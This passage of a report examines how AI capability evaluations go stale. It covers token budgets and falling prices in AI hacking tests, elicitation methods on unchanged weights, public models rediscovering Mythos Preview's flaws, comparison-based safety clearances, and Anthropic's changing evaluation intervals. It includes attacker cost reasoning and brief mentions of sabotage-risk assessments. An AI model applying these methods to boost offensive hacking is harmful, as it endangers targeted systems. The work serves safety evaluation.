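AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If this rate held, the model would succeed about 35% of the time at 100 million tokens. The rate cannot hold forever, since no score can exceed 100% and some models level off much earlier.

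In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published curves of score against tokens used for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Mythos Preview. Each model had five attempts at 71 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, but the threshold was low. A model counted as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

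They also tested five models on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of the models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one. The earlier checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it in April, so even the shape of a model's score curve may change from one checkpoint to the next.

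A token limit kept GPT-5.5 from reliably solving one hacking task. AISI normally limits its narrow hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, but not at the sixth. AISI reports that the model also solved the sixth every time without the limit.

In July, AISI calculated how much the token limit affects a model's time horizon, defined as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. AISI also found that the minimum number of tokens needed for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so failing a test that stops at 10 million is little evidence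 that a model cannot carry out an attack of that length.

These results do not extend to every kind of task. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, scores rose by only 0.3 points. METR also found little benefit from a larger budget when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Hacking may be unusual because the model can often tell whether an attempt has worked and try something else if not. In AISI's hacking tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. AISI did not run the tasks without this feedback, so the size of the feedback's effect is unknown.

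### When prices fall

A result from a test with a 50-million-token limit applies only to attackers who can afford no more than that. At a price of q dollars per token, an attacker with M dollars can buy M ÷ q tokens. If the test stopped at B tokens, its result no longer covers that attacker once q falls below M ÷ B.

Based on AISI's pattern, halving the price lets the attacker buy twice as many tokens for the same money, which adds roughly 5.4 points in the example above. If the price falls by 80%, the attacker can buy five times as many, which adds about 12.5 points.

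Current tests may not cover what even a modest attacker could afford at today's prices. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley) quotes AISI's July 2026 estimate that a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for almost 120 such runs, or for one run almost 120 times as long. Very long runs can be productive. AISI cites an Epoch AI test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made progress that earlier models could not.

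AISI estimated costs of $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. These figures compare different models, so they don't show how fast any one model's price falls. V4-Pro, the cheapest, was also weaker at hacking. AISI found that it got less far on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, while GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. Cost estimates can also be badly off. Crosley first estimated that one attempt by Mythos Preview cost $12,500, pricing every token at the output rate, and later called that figure a ceiling. The same number of tokens would cost $2,500 at the input rate.

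An attacker also cares about the cost per success, which Irregular proposes as a standard measure. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $50 and works one time in ten, each success costs $500 on average. A 10% success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying or has many similar targets.

A fall in price does not always require a new test. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so one long run shows what the score would have been at every smaller budget. A developer with such records can look up the score at the budget that attackers can now afford. It needs to rerun the model only when that budget exceeds the largest one it tested.

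Retesting at 50 million tokens is fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500. The cost rises quickly beyond that, because each further gain of the same size requires twice as many tokens. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from shorter runs. This would help, but it would not rule out a late success that there was no sign of in the shorter runs.

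### Contests and real targets

A model that does well in these contests may still fail against a real organisation. Each challenge is known to have a solution, and most test one skill in isolation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that a real attack can involve dozens of steps across several machines. The institute therefore built the simulation "The Last Ones", but it is still easier to attack than a real network. Nobody defends it, the model starts with access to the network, and it is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the designers also deliberately left a route through the network. When the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the simulation in one of ten attempts, NIST concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems when directed to do so and given initial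 access.

Evaluators reply that the tests are still useful for ruling out some capabilities. According to *Gemini 2.5*, a model that does poorly on the paper's older challenges cannot fully automate an attack. But it might still help a human attacker who needs it for only one part of the job. The argument also assumes that a poor score reflects a limit of the model, and GPT-4o could do better than its score of 26 out of 85.

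Some evaluators have made their tests more detailed. *Cybench* (2024) breaks each of its 40 professional-level challenges into smaller steps, so evaluators can see how far a model got before it failed. This matters for a safety margin, because a model that fails at the last step may need only a slightly better method or a larger budget to succeed. Google added 48 challenges to its tests, based on the skills needed in real attacks, including avoiding detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hardest, but only 1 of 13 hard challenges in the older set.

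AISI plans to add monitoring and active defences to its simulated networks. It has also let models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own working systems, with the same defences as the original. AISI reports that every model it used found something worth fixing, and that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the activity. It expects that models could find more weaknesses with larger token budgets.

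## When a newer model shows what older ones may also do

Since 2024, researchers have gone back to older models at least twice to look for abilities seen in newer ones, first long step-by-step reasoning and then skill at finding flaws in software.

### Reasoning in models released before o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that did about as well. Both companies had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but it was unclear whether this training had created a new ability or only brought out one that ordinary models already had. If they already had it, earlier tests had underestimated those models.

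In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get such reasoning from an existing model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven hours of chip time, which would cost about $31 at the rental price in Wei and colleagues' hacking experiment. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50%.

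They then added budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software replaced the ending with the word "Wait", which often led the model to find and correct a mistake. This raised the score to 56.7%, with two more problems solved. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the fine-tuned model improved from 49.0% to 59.6% but stayed well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

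The training behind these scores changed the weights, but it was cheap enough to count as elicitation. Muennighoff and colleagues also published their training data, so others can repeat the training. It is harder to say whether the ability was in the weights all along. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that it was. However, the worked solutions used in training came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, and the trained model may have learned some of the skill from them. Only about 54% of the solutions were correct, which suggests that the model learned a way of working more than particular answers.

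Google released that Gemini model after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so nobody could have used this exact method when Qwen2.5 came out. The newer model gave researchers both a reason to look again at the older one and the material to improve it. Cruder ways of choosing 1,000 examples from the same pool led to AIME scores about 30 points lower on average, so an evaluator who chose examples carelessly could have concluded that the method did not work.

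### Success somewhere in many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared existing models, with their weights unchanged, to versions trained further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its further-trained version at 128 attempts.

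Allowing more attempts per problem can change which model scores higher. Suppose the original model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on a test with each attempt, while the further-trained version always solves half of the problems and never the rest. With one attempt per problem, the original model's expected score is 1% and the further-trained version's is 50%. With 256 attempts, the original model's expected score rises to 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, while the other's stays at 50%.

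Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but did not enable them to solve new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, as in *s1*, did extend what a model could solve. The conclusion about reinforcement learning is still disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its full title, and Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training would change the result.

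A correct answer among 255 wrong ones is little use to someone who cannot tell which it is, and Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k measures the limits of a model's ability and not its practical value. Some successes may also be luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To rule out luck, the researchers read the original models' solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for five of the six clear cases from AIME 2024.

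How much the objection matters depends on whether the user can check the answers. Hackers usually can, so a high pass@256 is a warning if the target allows that many attempts. Someone following instructions for a dangerous biological experiment might need weeks of laboratory work to check each answer, so the score on a single attempt is more relevant in that case.

### Better single answers from unchanged weights

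Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got better single answers with no training and nobody checking the results. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and normally picks among them in proportion. Their method, power sampling, raises each probability to a power α, which favours the likeliest answers. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With α = 4, the first answer's share becomes

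0.4⁴ ÷ (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴), or about 61%.

No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of text. The software then picks a random point in the answer so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It tends to keep whichever version the model assigns the higher probability as a whole. After ten rounds of this, the model continues with the next block. On a typical maths problem, this method takes almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

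The table shows their results on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. "Low temperature" is a common setting that favours the most likely token at each step, without accounting for the rest of the answer. Only the last column involves changed weights.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
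|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

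These scores are for one final answer per problem, so the objection to pass@k does not apply. But an evaluator could have achieved much of the gain by lowering the temperature, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The reinforcement learning was also modest, so matching it is much easier than matching o1. It used only maths problems, and it made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming.

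Four months later, *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a version of power sampling that ran 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. A developer that had dismissed the method in October 2025 as too slow for an attacker would have needed to reconsider by February 2026.

Power sampling helps less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling did no better than choosing the most likely token every time. Every answer was limited to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling left more answers unfinished.

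Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the further-trained model nearly always began its answers with the word "Alright". They made the original model begin the same way, which raised its score to 13.2%, an increase more than a third as large as the one from reinforcement learning. The weights were the same and the change was easy to make, but an evaluator would be unlikely to think of it without seeing the newer model's answers. In another test, they replaced about 4% of the original model's tokens with the newer model's choices, which raised the score to 18.4%. That method needs both models running together, so the result is weak evidence of what the older weights can do alone.

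### Other models and the flaws that Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Two of the published examples became test cases for other models. One was in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, where code copied network data into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit. The other was a much subtler, 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, keeps track of missing network data.

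Three security companies soon tried these cases on models that were already public. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported tests in which AISLE gave small, cheap models only the flawed function. Vidoc Security, in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the right file and had them divide it into parts for separate agents to examine. Those agents could also look at other files. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared giving models the whole file with giving them only the function. All three companies sell tools for finding flaws, and each post supports its company's approach, so their results are best treated as leads to check. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, by David and Gervais (2026) of University College London, reported a more controlled test on six flaws, again with the right file supplied.

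| Test | Help given | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The function, with an explanation of its role | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified it in 8 of 8 runs each | Opus 4.6 explained it fully in 1 of 8 runs and partly in 7 |
| Semgrep | The whole file | GPT-5.4 partly explained it in 2 of 8 runs; Opus 4.6 never named it first | Opus 4.6 missed it in all 8 runs |
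| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided into parts | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, or both files for FreeBSD | GPT-5.5 found it in 3 of 3 runs | None of 3 models found it |

Critics objected most to AISLE's test. Semgrep argued that AISLE had described the flaw so precisely that the models only had to confirm it. An attacker, however, starts with thousands of files and does not know which function is flawed, or whether any is. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an online review of the dispute, a critic adds that AISLE's follow-up rediscovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw.

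AISLE's later check supports the criticism. After a reader asked whether the models could recognise repaired code, the company gave six of them the corrected FreeBSD function three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that calls everything flawed would also have found the original bug, so the perfect score in the first test means little. Fort argued that small models can do much of the analysis once other software has narrowed the search, but he did not claim that they could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

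The results for Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD flaw are more useful for deciding when to retest. The model missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's, where it had chosen how to divide the file. The companies used different prompts and tools and judged success differently, and Vidoc did only three runs. Still, a conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not find such a flaw in a file would have depended heavily on the set-up.

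David and Gervais gave each model three attempts at each of the six flaws. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. They call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier in their paper appears to be for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result should not count against Opus 4.7 until someone checks which model they ran. They also set a small budget of at most 20 turns and 15 minutes for each stage, whereas Anthropic had described a much larger search with many parallel attempts and a second review of the results. David and Gervais concluded that the public evidence did not separate the model's ability from the effects of Anthropic's method and budget.

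An attacker can buy some of the help that these tests gave the models. Vidoc spent less than $30 on each file it scanned, so scanning 1,000 files the same way would cost less than $30,000. The attacker would then have to sort through the false alarms. In David and Gervais's test, the three models reported 53 suspected flaws, only six of which were the assigned ones. A fair retest of an older model would therefore have to include both the search and the sorting, and count their cost against the attacker's budget.

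An attacker who finds a flaw also has to exploit it. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was ahead at finding flaws, since Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already scanned the code with other AI tools.

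Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had produced only two working exploits for Firefox in several hundred attempts. On ExploitBench, which gives models known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Anthropic found that every model could trigger the flaws but few got much further. The news about Mythos Preview was therefore a good reason to retest older models at finding flaws, but a weaker reason to think they had undetected skill at exploiting them.

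### Clearing one model by comparison with another

Some safety rules instead use comparison to clear a model. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, has such a rule in its 2025 safety framework. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside organisation's model that an evaluation has put definitively below a capability threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. Anthropic has also used a comparative test for its new models.

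The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, sets more conditions. It applies them separately to each kind of serious risk. A company first needs a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

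The other model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

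The company must also leave a margin for uncertain measurements and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety documents. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little left to do for those two models.

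Both rules rest on the same argument. Let C_A be the best performance anyone can get from the reference model A, and C_B the best anyone can get from the other model B. Then:

C_B ≤ C_A and C_A ≤ θ, so C_B ≤ θ.

Suppose ten models have been cleared by comparison with A, and someone then finds a method that takes A above the threshold. The second premise is now false, so all ten findings lose their support. The method may not work on the ten models, so they are not necessarily dangerous. But their low scores no longer show that they are below the threshold, and the developer needs new evidence for each.

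G42's rule does not specify what happens to the presumption if the finding about the outside model turns out to be wrong. G42 might not learn of the error, because another organisation controls the outside model and may have done the evaluation. Later improvements in elicitation could overturn the finding even though the rule includes the word "definitively".

Under the Code, if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or do the work it had skipped. This prevents the developer from relying indefinitely on a finding it knows to be wrong. But someone has to discover the problem first, and the dependent models can stay on the market in the meantime. The rule is weakest for reference models that were on sale before the Code, because they may never have had the full assessment.

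The first premise, that B is less capable than A, can also fail. A benchmark compares the two models using one method and one budget, and B may not do worse when each model is used with its best method. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the original models did worse than their further-trained versions when given a single attempt but better when given many. A rule based on single-attempt scores would have cleared the original model by comparison with the further-trained one, even though an attacker who could make 128 attempts might get more from the original.

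### Which models are comparable enough

A newer model is the best guide to what an older one can do when both come from the same original weights. The word "Alright" helped Qwen3-4B-Base because researchers had copied it from a model trained from those same weights. It might not help a model from another company. Even when two models share an origin, the older one may lack the newer one's skills, since further training can create skills that no prompt would elicit from the original.

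Similar scores also matter, but they should measure the ability in question. In AISLE's tests, Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the flawed OpenBSD code robust. Matching another model on the first task would have been weak evidence that it would match on the second. The scores should also come from tests with the same tools and at several budgets, so that a developer can see whether one model gains more from extra attempts.

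Overall rankings can help a developer decide which models to retest. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites an AISI finding that two Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. One of the two, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A new method that works on one of those older US models is therefore a stronger reason to retest the Chinese models than a success by Mythos Preview would be.

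If the newer model's skill came from new training, using the same prompt on the older model may achieve little, and lightly fine-tuning the older model on the newer one's answers is a better test.

A developer needs a much closer match between two models to clear one by comparison than to justify retesting it. A mistaken clearance can leave a dangerous model without proper safeguards, while an unnecessary retest mostly wastes money, often only a little. David and Gervais's 18 attempts cost about $61 with GPT-5.5 and $3.50 with Kimi K2.

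## Anthropic's evaluation intervals, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The early versions required the company to test again after a set rise in effective compute or a set number of months. Since February 2026 the policy has instead required regular reports on every model Anthropic offers to the public. The reports must cover old models every three to six months, but Anthropic no longer has to run new tests on them by any particular date.

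### Version 1.0: a fourfold step and three months

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training such a model and its safeguards against misuse before releasing one.

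The definition of ASL-3 already allowed for some elicitation, but only with techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. A model met the definition if it had the relevant capabilities as it stood, or if the best of those techniques could bring them out for less than 1% of the cost of training it. A model's refusals made no difference, because Anthropic expected that anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune the refusals away for less than that 1%.

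Anthropic set two triggers for testing whether a model was close to the next level. It would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Those improvements are the main reason that findings about unchanged weights go out of date, but it is unclear whether the three-month trigger applied to finished models. The rule covered testing "during model training and fine-tuning", and Anthropic wrote that its commitments mainly concerned future, more powerful versions of Claude.

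Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, which meant that its tests should raise the alarm well before a model became dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D. The alarm should then go off at D/6. In the worst case, a model in training is just below D/6 at one test, and the next test comes at

4 × D/6 = 2D/3.

The model would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous, so training could continue while Anthropic completed the tests.

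A finished model that has not triggered the alarm keeps the full sixfold buffer because it gets no further training. Only better elicitation can use up the buffer, but by Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates, a single good technique could use most of it or exceed it.

Version 1.0 also had a rule for models already on sale. If Anthropic found that it had under-elicited such a model's capabilities, and that the model could reach the warning threshold, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the safety buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, then investigate the mistake and change the policy.

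At that stage, Anthropic thought it might have to shorten the intervals. For more dangerous models, it suggested testing each time effective compute doubled, or keeping a larger buffer to allow for how quickly elicitation improves.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In the entry for October 2024, the company reviewed its own compliance with version 1.0 and listed four shortcomings:

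- It completed its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers.
- It had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading of the rules it should have done.

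Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk.

The three days matter little, and Anthropic used them to improve its elicitation, which it said led to better results. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the changelog to a later version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic adds that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

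The missing techniques were a bigger problem than the delay. Both techniques were well known by 2024, and either can raise a score considerably. Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to keep track of such gaps, but its log does not include the models' scores with and without the techniques.

A short interval helps little if each round leaves out the same technique. Testers learn something new about an unchanged model only if they use better elicitation than last time, and a team under constant deadline pressure may not have time to develop it. This is a good reason for a longer interval, although a company could also have kept the three-month interval and hired more testers.

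Anthropic found that its techniques could not confidently predict how much more effective compute would take a model to the threshold, so it could not confirm that it had met its target of a sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered this acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

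### Version 2.0: six months of accumulated improvements

Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024. Under it, Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of "both new and existing models, as needed", and then run a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this test in either of two ways:

- On automated tests in fields relevant to the risks, it had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold rise in effective compute.
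- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If neither condition applied, no further testing was necessary.

Unlike version 1.0, this wording clearly included existing models. In it, Anthropic also recognised that a model can become more capable while its weights stay the same. Anthropic wanted to measure how far elicitation had improved since the last assessment, but it had no metric for that, so it used calendar time. Even compute-equivalent gain can be calculated only after someone has tried the new technique.

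The wording leaves unclear whether the interval is counted separately for each model or restarts for all models whenever a new one is assessed. The policy compares a model with "the last model" that had a comprehensive assessment. Suppose Anthropic assesses model A in January and a new model B in May. By July, six months of improvements have accumulated since A's assessment, but only two since B's. If "the last model" means B, A needs no new assessment in July, and a company that assesses a new model every few months might never have to reassess an old one. Counting separately for each model fits the purpose of the rule better.

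In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic also had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". In the notation used earlier, C(t) had to be below θ on the day of the test and likely to stay there for some months. "Widely accessible" meant usable by a moderately resourced group without a large amount of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The company had to account for customers who fine-tuned the model through its products and for thieves who took the weights. It also had to test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability.

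Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation would improve before the next round, and how the model would then do on the same tasks. It admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. It also dropped a requirement to spend a fixed 1% of compute on elicitation, because a specific method can become outdated, and promised to match the effort it expected from attackers. Ideally, it would finish the tests and make its decision about a month after the model met either condition.

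Version 2.2, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept both triggers, and they remained in force until February 2026.

### Version 3: reports at set intervals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced these triggers with a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It describes the company's evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk.

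Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

| Versions | Rise in effective compute | Calendar | Allowance for later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Test at every fourfold rise | Test every three months | Sixfold buffer |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Full assessment at a fourfold rise | Full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements | Informal forecasts |
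| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | No set step | Report every three to six months | No set amount |

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly".

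The comparison has also changed since February. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it compares the new model with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed in public, including in the system cards that accompany new releases. The baseline can therefore rise with each release. If five successive models each improved by 10%, the fifth would be about 60% better than the starting point, yet the company might not consider any single step significant. The next Risk Report would still have to cover all five if they were on public sale, so the gap would last for months at most.

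The main requirement for an old model whose weights have not changed is that the report cover it. Anthropic promises to document capability evaluations and their results "for each in-scope model", but it does not promise to run new evaluations or use current elicitation methods. A report could therefore cite a result from the model's release two years earlier. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping.

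The requirement still has some force, because a Risk Report has to assess the current risk, and a company that knows its old result has become doubtful could not honestly rely on it. But someone has to notice that the result is doubtful, and the policy does not require anyone to check on a fixed date. Version 3.4 also does not repeat the 2023 rule on what to do if Anthropic finds that it has under-elicited a model it is selling.

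The possible delay is about the same as before. Since version 3.4, a report has had to describe the situation only as of a "coverage date", up to 30 days before publication. If someone publishes a much better scaffold the day after that date, Anthropic can leave it out of the report it publishes a month later and publish the next report six months after that. Nearly seven months may therefore pass before Anthropic has to account for the scaffold in a report. Under version 2.0, six months of improvements and a month of testing also came to seven months, but the company would then have had new test results.

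Version 3.4 also covers hacking less, although unchanged models have shown some of their largest gains there. Its four thresholds cover basic chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In version 2.0, Anthropic had listed hacking as an ability it would keep assessing, and hoped to publish updates about every six months. Anthropic still tests new models for hacking, and in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it describes their hacking abilities as the strongest overall of any models it has released. But the policy does not require Anthropic to retest older models for hacking regularly.

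### How the Risk Reports treat older models

The Risk Reports published so far concentrate on the strongest models. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic assesses the danger of novel chemical and biological weapons for a "featured model" and gives all other models about a page. In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses whether models might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" come up only after nearly 60 pages and get about a page. That leaves little room for new results on each older model, although Anthropic may have run tests it did not describe there.

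This approach in effect clears the older models by comparison, which G42 and the EU's Code of Practice also allow. It works only if the older model is weaker than the newer one in the relevant ability and has safeguards that are as good.

The first condition does not always hold, because a newer or more prominent model is not necessarily the most capable. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the August report's scores on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mythos Preview, one of the "other" models, scored 54.8%, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. That difference is small and may be chance. Model 2 scored higher than both, at 62.8%.

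The second condition depends on when the model was released. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for the models that it thought needed them (Anthropic, 2026). The safety case for a model released earlier with weaker protection rests on the finding that it lacked the dangerous ability. If such a model is still on sale, that finding matters more than it would for a newer model with strong filters, and comparing abilities alone cannot replace a new test.

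Regular reports can also correct old conclusions for reasons other than a change in a model's measured ability. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described how the August report downgraded a verdict from February because filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A policy that required only new capability tests might have missed the problem.

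New incidents can have the same effect. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking evaluations, and refers to the August report for this explanation.

Anthropic also published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview in April 2026, between the two general ones, with a section on observations that could change its assessment. This practice is useful for old models too, since a developer that has written down what would overturn a finding is more likely to recognise it when it appears. For a capability finding, the list could include a scaffold that adds a certain number of points on a related test, or a fall in token prices below a certain level.

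Outside reviewers have had limited means to check any of this. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge the company's reasoning but did not retest the models, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the reviewers report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

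### Why Anthropic changed course

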